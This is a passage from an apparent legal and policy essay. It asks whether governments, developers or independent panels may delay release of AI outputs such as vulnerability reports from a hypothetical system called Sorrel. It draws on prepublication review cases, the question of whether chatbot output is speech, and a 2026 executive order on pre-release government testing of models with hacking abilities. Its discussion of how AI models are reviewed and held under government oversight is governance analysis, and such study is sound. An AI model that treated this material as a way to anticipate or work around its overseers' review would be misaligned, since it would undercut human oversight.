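These orders can also come too late, because an inventor can describe an invention in public and still apply for a patent within a year. Nestor argues that a change in patent law in 2013 widened this gap. If Sorrel designed a dangerous enzyme and the laboratory never sought a patent, the Patent Office would not see it at all.

### Former officials' books

American intelligence and defence agencies require current and former staff to submit writing about their work for review before publishing it. Reviewers then remove anything classified. Five former employees challenged this system, called prepublication review, but lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021).

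The CIA aims to finish a review in 30 days, with more time for long or complex texts, and the National Security Agency (NSA) aims for 25 days. The Defense Department advises authors to submit a book at least 30 working days before publication. Four of the five plaintiffs described much longer waits.

| Author | Agency that received the book | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Timothy Edgar | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | about 3 months |
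| Richard Immerman | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | about 6 months |
| Mark Fallon | Defense Department | about 7 months |
| Melvin Goodman | CIA | 11 months |

People who sue are more likely to have had a bad experience, so these waits do not show what is typical. Earlier reviews of Goodman's writing had usually taken less than two months. The two longest waits in the table were for a book by a CIA whistleblower and a book on the use of torture, and both authors believed reviewers wanted to spare the CIA embarrassment.

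A right of appeal is of little use to an author who cannot wait for the result. Immerman appealed within the agency and could eventually print about 80% of what reviewers had first cut, but Edgar did not contest his cuts because he feared further delay and wanted to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

The appeals court agreed with the trial judge that the system was a reasonable way to protect secrets. The authors had signed secrecy agreements to get their jobs or their access to classified material. The judges also relied on Snepp v. United States, a 1980 Supreme Court decision, for the view that an agency can tell better than a former employee what a passage might reveal.

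The ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines Reply to Brief in Opposition* (2022) argues that Snepp conflicts with Freedman. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so a signed agreement still gives the government much of the power over former officials that Freedman denied to Maryland's censors.

The government also has more control over information that it created. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), an appeals panel applied the strictest constitutional test and still let the FBI remove figures on national security demands from Twitter's transparency report. Sorrel's reports contain no government secrets unless a customer supplies them, so neither ruling would give officials clear authority over the reports. But if the government made a secrecy agreement a condition of using Sorrel, it could claim a right to review what those users publish.

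### Is an AI system's answer speech?

The safeguards in Freedman protect expression, so they would apply to an AI output only if courts treated that output, or a person's use of it, as expression.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot over her son's death. In a pretrial ruling in May 2025, a federal district judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

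The answer may also depend on who wants to speak. If the government ordered Sorrel's laboratory to hold a flaw report, the laboratory would have to argue that text generated by a program is the laboratory's own speech, or that its customers have a right to read it. A customer who already had the report and wanted to print it would be in a stronger position, much like Morland's, because a person would have chosen to publish it.

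If courts decided that AI output was not speech, the government could more easily impose a waiting period on developers. It would still need a statute authorizing the delay, and the First Amendment would still apply if it tried to stop a journalist from quoting the output.

### Thirty days for the government

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It instructs officials to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The period ends when those partners get access, so the public may wait longer. There is no minimum, so a developer could offer a single day.

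The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order would not cover a model that designed dangerous proteins but could not break into computers. It also states that its section on model releases does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval, and it gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court.

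Trump had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). That draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pressed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The 30 days could be useful because the order also creates a clearinghouse, run with the AI industry, to look for software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. If officials used a new model to find flaws in hospital software, for example, the clearinghouse could help get them fixed before attackers had a model as capable. The order does not require this work to be finished before the model is released.

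CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials completed the detailed framework by early August but had not published it by September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish test results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot check what the officials tested or whether they asked for changes.

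The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, said the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Semafor compared the arrangement unfavourably with drug approval and car safety testing, which do not use secret methods. It also gave the best reason for secrecy, which is that the reviews give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack and defence, that it would want to keep private anyway.

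That is a reason for the government to hide the test questions and results, but not how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can object, since none of those would help an attacker.

The arrangement may also not be fully voluntary. Ten days after signing, the administration used export law to restrict two Claude models without a hearing, which may make companies hesitate to refuse a request. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a system in which a state commission sent book distributors "advisory" notices backed by the threat of prosecution. A developer relying on that case would have to show a comparable threat, which is difficult while the framework is secret.

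A review before release also doesn't cover how a company uses a model internally. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

### Laws outside Washington

The main AI laws elsewhere regulate developers and their models more than individual answers. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Britain has relied mainly on existing regulators and has no general AI statute.

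None of the three laws sets a general cap on how much a model may output or a fixed wait before it releases an answer. Narrower rules, such as those on services for children, may limit use in ways that resemble a cap. A developer could adopt either measure to meet its duty under the EU act to reduce risks, but the act does not require either.

### Who should decide?

A developer, a regulator or an independent panel could each decide how long to hold an output.

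| | Developer | Regulator | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the system, but not what foreign attackers already have | Has classified intelligence, but may lack specialists | Can combine specialists from several fields, if they get clearance |
| Conflict of interest | Sells the outputs, and may want to look careful or avoid blame | May want to use a flaw itself or avoid embarrassment | Smallest, though experts often have ties to the industry |
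| Speed | Immediate | Weeks to months in the cases above | Perhaps ten days for one case |
| Right of appeal | None, unless the contract provides one | Courts, though often late and at the applicant's expense | None, unless the panel's rules provide one |

The ten-day period comes from a proposal by Judge Warren. Before he issued his injunction, he offered the two sides a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. Its members would have needed security clearance and would have had ten days to recommend which passages the magazine should cut. Both sides had to agree to the panel, and it never met. The US board that reviewed the H5N1 papers did deliver its advice, but it had no power to enforce it.

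The NSA has a conflict of interest as a regulator. It breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so a flaw that Sorrel found could be useful to it while the maintainers did not know about it. If the agency could order a hold on the report, it might keep the flaw open while criminals found it too. Any such order should therefore leave the laboratory free to tell the maintainers.

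The developer is the only one of the three that sees an output before it leaves, so it has to make the first decision, but not the later ones. Sorrel's laboratory could hold a report for ten days on its own authority and then release it unless a panel agreed to a longer wait. The panel could hear from the customer, who otherwise has nobody to appeal to. If the customer already had the report and wanted to publish it against the panel's advice, the government would have to go to court and prove its case.

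Nobody has tried this arrangement with AI outputs, and it would work only for a small share of them. If the laboratory referred 1% of 1,000 daily reports and each case took ten days, the panel would have 100 cases open at any time.
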